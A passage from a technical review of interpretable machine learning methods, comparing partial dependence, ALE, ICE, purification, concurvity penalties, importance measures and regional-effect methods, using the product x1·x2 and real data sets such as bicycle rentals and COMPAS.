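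Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion about trees. They add up a model's PD curves and measure how well the sum reproduces the model's own predictions for new cases. In simulated data with correlations of 0.85 between all predictors, the sum explained 89% and 91% of the variance for two kinds of tree model, but only 54% for a neural network and 62% for a support vector machine, both smooth models. They suggest that smooth models extrapolate to extreme values while trees cannot go beyond the outputs they learned, but they didn't test this explanation.

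The two results are compatible because they concern different errors. Heiß and colleagues compare the PD curve of the fitted model with the PD curve of the true function. Selbæk and Hammer compare PD curves with the fitted model itself, on cases that occur. If a model learned x1·x2 perfectly, its PD curve would be a flat line, which would match the true function's PD curve but explain none of the model's predictions. Selbæk and Hammer's simulated functions contain such products, so part of the shortfall for the smooth models may come from what PD estimates rather than from bad extrapolation.

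On 13 real data sets, PD and ALE did not clearly differ by this measure. The summed curves explained 70% of the variance for PD and 71% for ALE. These are averages over many data sets and models, so there could still be large gaps for single predictors such as feeling temperature.

### Telling the two reasons apart

Grömping recommends drawing the ICE curves with the PD curve and marking each case's actual position on its curve. If the curves slope one way at the marks and another way elsewhere, as in her random-predictor forest, the PD curve depends mostly on predictions far from the data. The ICE curves of an exact product, by contrast, are straight lines, so each has the same slope at its mark as elsewhere.

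She also averages the ICE curves within groups of cases with similar values of a correlated predictor, and draws each average only over the range that occurs in its group. This reduces extrapolation but does not eliminate it. In her forest, the curve for x2 rose in the three groups with the highest x1 but fell slightly in the lowest quarter, where the true slope averages about +0.25.

Another check is to fit a different kind of model that predicts about equally well. The estimands stay the same, because they depend on the true function and the predictors. If the two models' ALE curves match but their PD curves don't, at least one model is extrapolating badly. Grömping did this with fuel consumption data for 392 cars, where a random forest and a linear regression with a few interactions each explained about 88% of the variance. For horsepower, the regression's PD curve differed from its ALE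 curve and from both of the forest's curves. She thinks this is probably because the regression's product terms become large for combinations such as high horsepower with a small engine, where the forest's predictions are flat. Refitting the same kind of model is a weaker check, because it reveals variance but not a bias that all the refits share, like that of XGBoost.

An analyst can check whether ALE's bins are causing estimation error by shuffling the predictor's values among the cases and computing ALE again. The result should match the PD curve. If it doesn't, the bins are too wide or contain too few cases.

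Selbæk and Hammer propose a quick test for dependence. They multiply each PD curve by a coefficient and choose the coefficients that best reproduce the model's predictions. This barely improved the fit when the predictors were independent, but improved it by 4% to 59%, depending on the model, when correlations were 0.85. The test can warn an analyst that PD and ALE may disagree, but it can't separate the two reasons for disagreement, because both require dependence.

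The logic of Apley and Zhu's simulations suggests a more direct check, which an analyst can run on real predictors:

1. Fit an additive model to the data.
2. Replace each response with the additive model's prediction plus random noise of about the same size as its residuals.
3. Refit the original kind of model to these artificial responses and draw its PD and ALE curves.
4. Repeat this several times and record the gap between the curves.

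The true function is now additive, so any gap between the PD and ALE curves is estimation error. If the gap in the real analysis is no larger than these gaps, it gives no evidence that the estimands differ. A much larger gap suggests a real interaction, but it doesn't show what the true function does where there are no data. With the bicycle data, this check would show whether such a network can produce a PD curve that rises past 40 °C and an ALE curve that peaks at 26 °C even when the true function is additive.

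## What goes wrong when main effects are used without interactions?

An additive model contains only main effects. Other analysts have a model with interactions but leave them out of their analysis, for instance when they compare two groups one predictor at a time or rank predictors by how much their curves vary. In all these cases, the choice of main effect can change the conclusion.

### An additive model of two interacting predictors

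Zhang and colleagues test additive models on the function

f = min(x1, x2) − 0.1x1 − 0.1x2

where min(x1, x2) is the smaller of the two values and the predictors are standard normal with correlation 0.9. They describe −0.1x1 and −0.1x2 as the individual effects, which slope downward, and min(x1, x2) as the interaction, which rises.

Raising x1 slightly changes the minimum only if x1 is the smaller value. The local effect of x1 is therefore 0.9 when x1 is below x2 and −0.1 when it is above. Each happens in half of the cases, so the local effect averages +0.4. PD and ALE both have this average slope, but they distribute it differently:

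| Main effect of x1 | Slope at x1 = −2 | Slope at x1 = 0 | Slope at x1 = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Term in the formula | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| PD | 0.88 | 0.40 | −0.08 |
| ALE | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.22 |

The PD curve turns downward above x1 = 1.28 because few x2 values in the whole population are higher than that. Among cases with x1 = 2, about a third have an x2 above 2, so the ALE curve still rises there.

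Neither method gives −0.1x1. The minimum of two numbers is half their sum minus half the distance between them, so we can also write the function as

f = 0.4x1 + 0.4x2 − ½|x1 − x2|

At this correlation, x1 and x2 are close together and the last term varies little. The two rising lines account for 97% of the variance of f. The downward slopes come from one way of writing the formula, in which the "interaction" contains most of each predictor's own effect. Any of the rules for splitting a function would fix this problem with the definition.

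An additive model that fits this function well will therefore have two curves that mostly rise. The curves predict the output accurately, but in the half of cases where x1 is above x2, a slight increase in x1 lowers the output. The mistake would be in reading the curve for x1 alone as if it applied to each case, not in the definition. A reader could not detect this mistake from the model's 97% accuracy.

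### Penalties on correlated curves

When predictors depend strongly on each other, an additive model can often raise one curve and lower another with little effect on its predictions. Statisticians call this concurvity. *Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) gives an upper limit on the harm this can cause.

The proof in *Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks* implies that, for jointly normal predictors with correlation 0.9, the typical error of a single curve can be up to 2.3 times that of the predictions. At correlation 0.99, it can be up to 7 times.

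Siems, Ripken and colleagues (2023), in *Curve Your Enthusiasm*, propose a remedy. While the model trains, they add a penalty to its prediction error:

λ × (average absolute correlation between pairs of fitted curves)

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the first test, the response equals x1, so x2 has no effect. When x1 and x2 are identical, a model without the penalty uses both, while a penalised model uses one or the other, depending on its random starting point. When the correlation is 0.9, the penalised model usually picks x1, which is correct.

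Siems and colleagues trained 60 models with the penalty and 60 without it on the California housing data. Without the penalty, the curves for two correlated predictors, households and population, largely cancelled each other out. The penalty kept both contributions small and made importance scores vary less between models, but it raised the average test error by about 10%, from 0.58 to 0.64. For strongly correlated pairs such as latitude and longitude, it again tended to make a model rely on one of the two.

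Picking one predictor is right if only one matters, as in both of their simple simulations with two predictors. But suppose the true function is x1 + x2 and the two predictors have correlation 0.9. The correct curves are two straight lines, which also have correlation 0.9. Two straight lines can be uncorrelated here only if one of them is flat, and the best such fit is 1.9x1 with nothing for x2. This is the M plot of x1, and it still explains 95% of the variance. A strong penalty therefore gives up additive recovery, which PD and ALE both have.

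Zhang and colleagues applied the penalty to the min(x1, x2) function. As they increased λ, the fitted curves became less correlated but still depended on each other nonlinearly, so it was still hard to tell what each predictor contributed. Zero correlation is a weak requirement. For example, a line in x1 and a parabola in x2 are uncorrelated at any ρ when the predictors are jointly normal with mean zero. Zhang and colleagues suggest penalising nonlinear dependence too, but when predictors depend on each other, the correct curves usually do as well.

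In the running example, x1·x2, the penalty can create the problem it was designed to remove. At ρ = 0.9, the best additive fit consists of two equal parabolas, which together explain 98.9% of the variance and have a correlation of 0.81. Dropping one parabola and refitting the other removes the correlation but lowers the variance explained to 90%. Adding 0.67x1 to one curve and subtracting 0.67x2 from the other also removes the correlation, but lowers the variance explained only to 94%, because the two lines nearly cancel. A strong penalty would therefore produce the tilted parabolas rather than a single one. An analyst would see an upward trend for x1 and a downward trend for x2, or the reverse, although the function is symmetric in the two predictors.

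So the penalty changes what a main effect means, and reading the interactions as well would not correct this. Siems and colleagues left models with pairwise interactions to future work. *The Quadrilateral Loss* (2026) describes the penalty as a way to choose among equivalent decompositions and proposes combining it with a penalty on interactions, but does not test the combination.

Choosing one predictor from a correlated group can also be arbitrary. In another example from Zhang and colleagues, the response depends directly on x1, x5 and x6, and x5 is approximately x3². A model with x1, x5 and x6 has a test error of 0.528. Replacing x5 with x3 raises the error only to 0.539, but the second model would show an effect of x3 and none of x5.

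### Real models before and after purification

A different weakness of models with pairwise interactions is that, unless the modeller imposes a rule, the training algorithm determines how much of each effect ends up in the main-effect curves. Purifying such a model moves whatever main effects can express out of the interactions without changing any prediction. Lengerich and colleagues purified several of these models and compared the plots before and after.

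Lengerich and colleagues first examined COMPAS, a system that predicts whether defendants will reoffend and that courts use to guide bail decisions. Using data on defendants in Broward County, Florida, they trained models to imitate the COMPAS score and to predict actual reoffending. Many of the main effects that boosted trees learned directly had the opposite sign to those from other additive models. After purification, the boosted trees agreed with the other models much better. Someone auditing the system for bias could therefore have reached opposite conclusions about a predictor from the same predictions.

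The result also depended on whether Lengerich and colleagues used a uniform distribution, the distribution of the observed data or a mixture of the two as weights. The choice clearly changed the strength of the main effects. It is less clear whether it changed their signs, because they write in one place that it occasionally did and in another that it did not.

In a model of California house prices, the unpurified interaction between latitude and longitude placed the most expensive property in the Pacific Ocean. Lengerich and colleagues trace this to the influence of Los Angeles and San Francisco. A point with the latitude of Los Angeles and the longitude of San Francisco lies in the ocean, where there are no houses, like the empty corners in the running example. The error disappeared after purification.

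The models for their third data set, MIMIC-III, predict whether intensive-care patients die in hospital. One model, GA2M, fits main effects first and interactions afterwards, which leaves less for purification to move. Purification barely changed its age curve but noticeably changed the one from the boosted trees. Even in GA2M, though, purification considerably changed the curve for blood urea nitrogen, a measure of kidney function, because this predictor is involved in many interactions. The shape of that curve near 50 depended on the weights. Some purified curves were also less smooth, which suggests that the interactions had masked noise.

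These results come as plots, but Lengerich and colleagues also give a numerical example. Wright, Ziegler and König had tested in 2016 whether random forests can find interactions between genetic variants, using simulated data with known coefficients. Purifying those coefficients with uniform weights gives a different picture of what the simulations contained:

| Type of simulation | Each main effect as written | Each main effect, purified | Size of interaction, purified |
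|---|---|---|---|
| "Interaction only" | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| "Redundant" | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| "Synergistic" | 1 | 1.5 | 0.25 |

The "interaction only" data do have main effects, and the interaction is equally strong in all three simulations. Lengerich and colleagues conclude that forests find an interaction more easily when its predictors have strong main effects, whereas the original study seemed to show that forests are poor at finding interactions.

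In all these cases, the unpurified main effects were defined only by what the algorithm or formula produced. An analyst could still have worked out the model's predictions correctly by reading the main effects together with the interactions. Purification gives the main effects an explicit definition, but the analyst then has to justify the choice of weights.

### Comparing two groups

Economists often want to know why an average outcome differs between two groups, such as graduates of a job training programme in two cities. The groups may have different predictor values, or the same values may lead to different outcomes in each group. A standard method, the Kitagawa–Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition, separates these explanations and divides each among the predictors, but it assumes linear models.

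*Common Functional Decompositions Can Misattribute Differences in Outcomes Between Populations* (Quintero, Stephenson and colleagues, 2025) extends it to other models by replacing the linear terms with those of a functional decomposition. To measure how far the relationship itself differs between two groups, H and K, the paper keeps the cases of group H, replaces each term of H's model with the corresponding term of K's model, and records the change in that term's average. If both groups have the same function, every change should be zero.

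They show that this can fail for ALE with the product x1·x2. In group H, x1 has mean 1 and x2 has mean 0. In group K, x1 has mean 0 and x2 has mean μ. The predictors are independent in both groups and have variance 1. With μ = 2, the full calculation is:

| Term | Group H | Group K | Change in average over H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Main effect of x1 | 0 | 2x1 | +2 |
| Main effect of x2 | x2 | 0 | 0 |
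| Interaction | (x1 − 1)·x2 | x1·(x2 − 2) | −2 |

The function and the mean output, 0, are the same in both groups. Yet in the main effect of x1, the third row from the bottom of the calculation, K's relationship between x1 and the outcome appears to add 2. This happens because the main effect of x1 is an average over x2, which averages 0 in one group and 2 in the other. A difference in the predictors therefore appears as a difference in the relationship. PD gives the same terms because the predictors are independent.

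The false changes always cancel, because the terms in each group add up to the same function. The total for the relationship is therefore correct, and only its division among the terms is wrong. A reader who also looks at the interaction can see the cancellation, but +2 is still a wrong answer about x1, so the definition is at fault for this purpose.

The problem can occur without interactions. In another example from Quintero and colleagues, the function is x1 + x2, and the mean of x1 is 0 in H and μ in K. Functional ANOVA centres each main effect within its own group, so the main effect of x1 is x1 in H and x1 − μ in K. The constant absorbs the difference. This case is milder because the two curves have the same shape and differ only in height.

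A difference in correlation alone changes the shape of the ALE curves for x1·x2 and also produces false changes. Suppose all predictors are standard normal, with correlation 0 in H and 0.9 in K. The ALE main effects average zero in both cases, so they contribute nothing, but the constant contributes +0.9 and the interaction −0.9.

Quintero and colleagues prove that functional ANOVA avoids false changes for every function only if the groups have identical predictor distributions. For predictors with countably many values, they prove under smoothness conditions that a decomposition always avoids false changes only if its terms don't depend on the predictor distribution. They conjecture a similar result for continuous predictors. A decomposition that always uses a uniform distribution meets this requirement, but it averages over regions without data, a problem that ALE and generalized functional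 ANOVA were meant to avoid.

Another solution is to compute both groups' terms with one shared distribution, such as the pooled data, so that identical functions have identical terms. This requires each group's fitted model to be accurate for the other group's cases.

### Ranking predictors by importance

Many analysts want a single number for how much each predictor matters. Greenwell, Boehmke and McCarthy (2018), in *A Simple and Effective Model-Based Variable Importance Measure*, measure how far a predictor's PD curve is from flat. For numerical predictors, they use the standard deviation of the curve's height. In a model of house prices in Ames, Iowa, their ranking closely matched the model's built-in ranking, except that two of the top predictors swapped places.

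In the running example, both PD curves for x1·x2 are flat, so the PD-based importance measure of Greenwell and colleagues gives both predictors an importance of zero, even though the output depends only on these two predictors. Greenwell and colleagues recommend their measure over the t-statistics of a regression when a predictor appears in several terms, including interactions, and write that PD does not suffer from the same drawbacks. But they also warn that PD plots can mislead when interactions are substantial, and they suggest a separate PD-based measure for interactions.

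*Sparse Deep Additive Model with Interactions* (2025) proves that the main effects of interacting predictors vanish only under special symmetries, which it describes as rare in practice. Its method therefore screens predictors by their main effects first, then searches for interactions only among those that pass. With 1,000 predictors there are 499,500 pairs, but if 20 pass the screening there are only 190. The zero means in the running example are one of these special symmetries. If x2 had mean 0.1, the PD curve for x1 would be 0.1x1. But a main effect this weak is easy to miss, and a ranking would still place x1 far too low.

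Zhu and Apley define a main-effect importance from ALE instead, as the variance of the ALE curve over the data. For the product this is

Var[½ρ(X1² − 1)] = ¼ρ² × 2 = ρ²/2

It is 0.405 at ρ = 0.9 but zero at ρ = 0, as with PD. Switching from PD to ALE therefore helps only to the extent that the correlation turns part of the product into a main effect.

For this reason they add a total-effect importance, which includes interactions of every order:

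1. Divide the range of x1 into bins and compute each case's local effect, as for an ALE plot, but don't average them.
2. Join one local effect from each bin into a curve, and repeat until there is a whole collection of curves.
3. Shift the curves so that they are all zero at one common value of x1, chosen to make the result of the next step as small as possible.
4. Take the variance of the heights, over all the curves and all the values of x1 in the data.

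Zhu and Apley prove that if x1 doesn't interact with any other predictor, all the curves coincide and the total equals the main-effect importance. They also prove that if x1 does interact with another predictor, the total is larger.

Step 2 needs a rule for which local effects to join. One version ranks them by size within each bin, then joins the smallest with the smallest and so on. In the running example, the local effects among cases with X1 = z are normal with mean ρz and variance 1 − ρ². A curve that stays q standard deviations above the average therefore has slope ρz + q√(1 − ρ²). Starting from zero at x1 = 0, its height is

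½ρx1² + q√(1 − ρ²)·x1

Over the collection, q is standard normal and independent of x1, so the variance is

ρ²/2 + (1 − ρ²) = 1 − ρ²/2

The first part is the main-effect importance, and the second is the spread of the local effects around the ALE slope.

| Correlation ρ | PD main effect | ALE main effect | ALE total effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.045 | 0.955 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
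| 0.9 | 0 | 0.405 | 0.595 |

The gap between the last two columns is how much an analyst would miss by looking only at the ALE main effect, and it shrinks as ρ rises.

Other total-effect measures behave differently when predictors are correlated. A common one from sensitivity analysis is the average variance of the output when x1 varies and the other predictors stay fixed. For the product, it equals 1 − ρ², which is 0.19 at ρ = 0.9 and approaches zero as ρ approaches 1. Zhu and Apley object to this shrinkage in linear models too. If x1 and x2 each have coefficient 1 and their correlation is 0.9, and an independent x3 has coefficient 0.5, the measure is 0.19 for x1 and 0.25 for x3, although the coefficient of x1 is twice as large.

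When a model's output is jagged, joining local effects by size also sorts random noise into curves that look very different. A second version uses a tree-based algorithm to join cases with similar values of the other predictors. Zhu and Apley compared the two versions on 10,000 simulated cases that included a predictor with no interactions. The correct importance of that predictor, measured as a standard deviation, was 1.15. For a random forest, the first version gave 1.77 and the second gave 1.24. The total effect therefore depends partly on how the local effects are joined, while the ALE curve does not.

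*Variable importance without impossible data* (2022) makes a more general point with an example of exposure and immunity.

In *Variable importance without impossible data*, either of the two predictors can be the more important one, depending on which combination of their values most people have. Every importance score, main or total, depends on the distribution of the predictors as well as on the function.

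Zhu and Apley's analysis of bicycle rentals shows how much a ranking can change on real data. They fitted a neural network to the logarithm of hourly rentals over 17,333 hours, with ten predictors. These are some of their results, as standard deviations:

| Predictor | Main effect (rank) | Total effect (rank) |
|---|---|---|
| Hour | 1.233 (1) | 1.983 (1) |
| Feeling temperature | 0.262 (2) | 0.363 (3) |
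| Working day | 0.090 (5) | 0.561 (2) |
| Holiday | 0.025 (10) | 0.268 (5) |

An analyst who kept only the four predictors with the largest main effects would drop the working-day indicator, which has the second-largest total effect. Its strongest interaction is with the hour. Rentals peak in the morning and evening rush hours on working days but not on other days. The small main effect is a correct average of these differences, and the analyst's mistake would be to treat its size as the importance of the predictor.

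## What can be reported instead of a single main-effect curve?

An analyst can show the interaction between hour and working day directly, either by plotting the two predictors together or by drawing separate hour curves for working days and days off. Some of these displays also make the choice between PD and ALE matter less.

### Joint plots of two predictors

A second-order ALE plot is a contour map with one predictor on each axis. It can show the interaction alone, or the sum of the mean output, both main effects and the interaction. Apley and Zhu drew both versions for hour and weather in their bicycle model, with weather coded from 1 (best) to 4 (worst).

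The map of the interaction alone is useful for judging the interaction's size. Its values run from about −50 to +60 rentals per hour, a range almost as large as that of the main effect of weather. But the map is misleading about direction. Around midnight the interaction rises as the weather worsens, which wrongly suggests that people prefer to cycle in bad weather. When the main effects are added back, worse weather lowers rentals at every hour. The main effect of weather subtracts an average loss that is too large for an hour with few rentals, and the interaction rises around midnight only to correct this.

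The same thing happens with x1·x2. Its ALE interaction is x1·x2 − ½ρ(x1² + x2²), whose slope in x1 is x2 − ρx1. At ρ = 0.9, x1 = 2 and x2 = 1, that slope is −0.8, although the output rises by 1 per unit of x1. At this correlation, the slope of the interaction alone has the wrong sign in 36% of cases.

Adding the main effects back gives x1·x2 again, and PD gives the same surface. With two predictors, then, an analyst who plots the full surface doesn't have to choose between the methods. (With more predictors the surfaces can differ, because each method still has to average over the remaining ones.)

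A weakness of the full surface is that it gives corners without data as much space as the rest. A map of the product x1x2 shows −4 at x1 = 2, x2 = −2 just as clearly as +4 at x1 = x2 = 2, even if the first combination never occurs. Grömping overlays contours of the predictors' distribution on her maps, so readers can see which combinations are likely to occur.

### Curves for separate groups of cases

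For strongly correlated predictors, Grömping prefers her stratified PD plot to a joint PD plot because it shows much more clearly where the data support each curve. The stratified plot has one PD curve of x1 for each group of cases with similar x2, drawn only over that group's range of x1.

The stratified plot restricts only the range over which each curve is drawn, so every point on a curve is an average over the same cases. If the analyst instead cut each ICE curve to its plausible range before averaging, different points would be averages over different cases, and the result would move towards an M plot.

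For the product, each group's curve is a straight line through the origin, with the group's average x2 as its slope. With four equal groups and ρ = 0.9, the plot contains these lines:

| Group of cases | Slope of the PD line for x1 | x1 values in the group (mean ± 2 standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter of x2 | −1.27 | −2.4 to 0.1 |
| Second quarter | −0.32 | −1.2 to 0.6 |
| Third quarter | 0.32 | −0.6 to 1.2 |
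| Highest quarter of x2 | 1.27 | −0.1 to 2.4 |

The lines on the left fall and the lines on the right rise, so the plot has roughly the shape of the ALE parabola, but it also shows that the two sides belong to different cases. At ρ = 0 each line would keep its slope but cover the whole range, so the lines would form a fan. The plot therefore shows the interaction in the slopes and the dependence in the ranges, which no single curve does.

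Grömping applied the method to her fuel consumption data, where engine displacement and horsepower have a correlation of 0.90. She plotted the effect of displacement in a random forest separately for five horsepower groups. Fuel economy falls as displacement rises, most steeply in the group with the least horsepower and hardly at all in the group with the most. The curve for the most powerful cars starts with a steeper drop, but she notes that the data don't really support it. Her linear regression, which fits about as well, predicts that fuel economy rises slightly with displacement at high horsepower. Both models thus suggest that the effect is weaker in powerful cars, but the data aren't enough to tell whether it reverses.

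Grouping the cars by horsepower also partly groups them by weight and number of cylinders, because all three are correlated. This reduces extrapolation further, so she thinks stratifying can be useful even without an interaction. But it also means the differences between the five curves can't be attributed to horsepower alone.

If running the model is slow, the analyst can shuffle displacement within each horsepower group and compute ALE curves for the groups. In the car data, these curves came close to the stratified PD curves. The shortcut doesn't produce ICE curves, so the analyst can't see the variation within each group.

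Dependence doesn't disappear within a group either. In the highest quarter of x2, the correlation between x1 and x2 is still 0.71.

### The spread around an average

Another option is to keep the single curve and show how much individual cases differ from it, as ICE curves do for PD. For the product, the ICE curves are straight lines that fan out around the flat PD curve, which shows that x1 does have an effect. However, they extend into the empty corners.

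RHALE, the method of Gkolemis and colleagues, does the same for ALE using only local effects near the data. The upper panel of its plot shows the ALE curve with a shaded band. The lower panel shows the mean and standard deviation of the local effects in each bin, along with a violin plot, a smoothed outline of their distribution.

Since wide bins exaggerate the spread and narrow bins contain few cases, RHALE chooses the bins automatically. It looks for the set of bins that minimises

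Σ (1 − α·nₖ/n) · sₖ² · wₖ

where sₖ² is the variance of the local effects in bin k, wₖ is the width of the bin, and nₖ of the n cases fall into it. The variance is larger when the average local effect changes within a bin, which favours narrow bins there. The factor with α, typically 0.2, is a discount for bins with many cases. Each bin must also hold a minimum number of cases, typically a twentieth of the data. The algorithm considers only edges on a regular grid and finds the cheapest combination by dynamic programming, building up from the cheapest way to reach each earlier edge. With up to about 100 candidate bins this takes a couple of seconds.

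In one test, the slope of the effect took the values 2, −2, 5, −10 and 0.5 over intervals of different lengths, and an interaction added spread to the local effects. With 500 cases, RHALE estimated both the average local effects and their spread more accurately than any number of equal-width bins. For a smooth quadratic effect, it was nearly as accurate as the best number of equal-width bins, which an analyst wouldn't know in advance.

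For the product, the average local effect is zero everywhere when ρ = 0, so a single bin is best. When ρ = 0.9, the average changes steadily with x1, so merging bins hides some of that change.

The lower panel is more trustworthy than the band in the upper one. The formula for the band adds up the bins' squared contributions, as if a case's local effects in different bins were uncorrelated. In the product, a case has the same local effect, x2, at every x1. So at ρ = 0, cases that start with the same output have outputs with a standard deviation of 4 after x1 has moved by 4. The band is ±4 with one bin, but ±1 with 16 equal bins.

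Gkolemis and colleagues also compare RHALE with PD and ICE on a function that rises with x1 + x2 until the sum reaches ½, falls until it reaches 1, and then stays at zero. The two predictors are nearly equal. The RHALE curve for x1 rises, falls and then stays flat, with almost no spread, while the ICE curves differ widely. The function has an interaction, because the value of x1 at which it turns depends on x2, but Gkolemis and colleagues count it as having none and the ICE curves as wrong. Both methods describe the function correctly, ICE over the whole range and RHALE for the cases that occur.

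The spread of local effects supports a firm conclusion in their neural network for California house prices. The effects of latitude and median income both vary a lot, but latitude lowers the predicted price and income raises it for almost every case. If the local effects had mixed signs, the plot would not show which other predictor was responsible. They acknowledge a different limitation, which is that the violin plots show the kind of variation only within a bin and show only its size across bins.

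### Regions where the effects are alike

Regional methods search for the responsible predictor. They split the data by simple rules, such as "working day" or "x2 above 0", until the effects within each region are nearly the same for all cases, and then draw a separate curve for each region. *REPID* (Herbinger et al., 2022) does this for the PD curve of one predictor. Its successor, GADGET, also by Herbinger and colleagues, handles several predictors at once and also works with ALE and with plots based on Shapley values, which divide each prediction among the predictors.

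Both need a measure of how much the effects differ within a region A. For x1 it is

R(A) = Σ Σ [h(x1, x2⁽ⁱ⁾) − average of h(x1, ·) in A]²

where one sum runs over the cases i in the region and the other over a grid of x1 values. For PD, h is the height of a case's ICE curve after shifting the curve to average zero. Without the shift, R would also include the main effects of other predictors. For ALE, h is the local effect, and each case counts only in its own bin of x1. Once h has this form, Herbinger and colleagues prove, R depends only on interactions that involve x1.

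The algorithm is that of an ordinary regression tree with a different target:

1. Choose the predictors whose curves should become reliable and the predictors that may define regions.
2. For every possible split, compute R in both halves and add it up over all the predictors of interest.
3. Keep the split with the smallest total.
4. Repeat within each half until the regions become too small, the tree too deep, or the improvement too slight compared with that of the previous split.

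A test function in *REPID* shows how the criterion ranks splits. The slope of x2 is −8, plus 8 if x1 is positive and plus 16 if x3 is 0. Each condition holds about half the time, independently of the other. For the exact function, splitting on x3 removes 80% of the variation in the slope and splitting on x1 removes 20%, so the first split is on x3.

Herbinger and colleagues used a similar function in which x1 has slope +3 when x3 is positive and −3 otherwise. The overall PD curve of a neural network was almost flat. One split, at x3 = −0.003, removed 99% of the variation, and the slopes in the two regions were 2.9 and −2.9. They then made x1 and x3 correlated and repeated the analysis 30 times. Up to a correlation of 0.7, the PD and ALE versions both always split on x3 first. At 0.9, the ALE version still always did, but the PD version did so in only 70% of the repetitions with a neural network,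 because it relied on extrapolated predictions.

For a random forest fitted to hourly bicycle rentals, the ALE version split the data once, by working day. This removed 88% of the variation in the effects of hour and working day. When splits on temperature were also allowed, the algorithm divided the working days by temperature. The variation in the effect of hour then fell by a further 15%, but the variation in the effect of temperature barely changed. The paper calls such interactions asymmetric. Mathematically, an interaction is symmetric, because the mixed derivative doesn't depend on the order of differentiation, but a split can improve one predictor's curve much more than another's.

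Regions can also show differences that an overall curve hides. In a model that imitated COMPAS risk labels for 3,373 defendants, average predictions differed only slightly by ethnicity and gender. The algorithm split the defendants into four regions by age and number of prior crimes. The differences by ethnicity and gender were especially large among people over 32 with many prior crimes and among younger people with few.

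Letting every predictor define regions can produce false splits. Herbinger and colleagues propose a screening step called PINT to prevent this. They shuffle the responses, refit the model many times, and keep a predictor only if its R exceeds 95% of the values from the shuffled data. In a simulation where x3 was correlated with x2 but didn't interact with anything, PINT always removed x3. Without PINT, the algorithm also split on x3. They don't present PINT as a formal test, because shuffling the responses produces only one of the many possible kinds of data without interactions. PINT can also keep too many predictors when predictors are strongly dependent and a false effect is easier to learn than the true one.

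### Splitting x1·x2 into regions

That simulation contained the product term −2x1·x2 and needed more regions than a function that switches between two slopes. With 500 cases and screening, splitting typically produced four regions for PD and six or seven for ALE, and 7% to 18% of the variation in the effects of x1 and x2 remained.

The running example shows why. If the analyst wants the effect of x1 and allows splits only on x2, the best first split is at x2 = 0. The local effect of x1 is then positive for every case in one region and negative for every case in the other, so its sign no longer varies within a region. Its size still ranges from nearly 0 to more than 2. By the PD criterion, two regions remove 64% of the variation, and four regions, with cuts at −0.98, 0 and 0.98, remove 88%. No finite number of regions removes all of it, because the local effect changes continuously with x2.

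The measured reduction in variation from a split also depends on the criterion. At ρ = 0.9, the split at x2 = 0 removes 64% of the variation by the PD criterion but only 31% by the ALE criterion. ALE compares only cases with similar x1, and almost all cases with x1 near 2 have positive x2, so the split changes little there. An analyst who requires a split to remove half of the variation would accept this one only under PD.

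Within the region where x2 is positive, the PD curve for x1 is a line with slope 0.80. The ALE curve at ρ = 0.9 has slope 0.35 at x1 = 0 and 1.80 at x1 = 2. The two curves still differ in shape, but both show the output rising with x1, which is true of every case in the region. The overall curves don't show a shared direction that holds for every case.

Dependence also leaves parts of each region nearly empty. Out of 1,000 cases at ρ = 0.9, about 500 have a positive x2, but only about one of those has x1 below −1. A regional curve drawn over the full range of x1 would extrapolate in those parts, so Grömping's rule of drawing only the supported range is just as necessary for regions that an algorithm finds.

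### Models built from regional curves

Regional plots explain a model that already exists. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) builds the prediction itself from regional curves, in what it calls conditionally additive local models (CALMs):

prediction = constant + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ; region of the other predictors)

Each predictor has its own small tree, which determines which of the predictor's curves applies, given the values of the other predictors. In the bicycle data, the hour has one curve for working days and another for days off. Humidity doesn't interact with any other predictor, so it keeps a single curve, whereas GADGET's shared tree would split humidity's curve along with the hour's.

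Training starts with an accurate black-box model. The algorithm grows trees for the predictors whose effects vary most, using GADGET's measure of variation. By default, it uses PD and allows at most four regions per predictor. It then keeps only the trees that noticeably improve an additive approximation to the black-box model, since an interaction between x1 and x2 doesn't require a tree for each. Finally, it fits the curves to the original data.

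On 24 data sets, CALMs were more accurate than an ordinary additive model on 11 and about equal on 13. They were more accurate than a leading additive model with pairwise surfaces on one, about equal on 12 and less accurate on 11. CALMs needed about eight extra curves on average, while the model with surfaces used about 15 surfaces. Using regions can lose some accuracy when an interaction changes continuously in both predictors, as x1·x2 does. On an artificial function with such a term, log|x2|·sin(πx3/2), the ordinary additive model explained 53% of the variance, the CALM with four ranges of x3 explained 96%, and the model with surfaces explained 97%.

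In a small study, 25 people answered questions about how the hour affects rentals. They got 54% right using regional curves and 34% right using a main-effect curve with heatmaps. The study didn't balance the order or the data sets between the two displays, which could explain some of the gap.

The two hour curves show that moving from 8 to 10 am lowers predicted rentals by 353 on working days and raises them by 134 on days off. But moving past 6:30 am, marked by a dotted line in the plot, also changes which temperature curve applies. This adds a jump of 36 to 334 rentals that the hour curves don't include. The interaction between hour and temperature is in the temperature curves, so a CALM too has to assign an interaction to one of the predictors involved.

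The default settings are poorly suited to strongly correlated predictors. If the black-box model learned x1·x2 exactly, both PD curves would be flat, and the additive approximation would explain none of the variance before the algorithm added trees. The algorithm would therefore add regions, although at ρ = 0.9 two ordinary curves fitted to the data explain 98.9% of the variance. The paper recommends RHALE instead of PD for such data. An approximation starting from the two ALE curves would already explain 98%, leaving at most 2% for regions to add.
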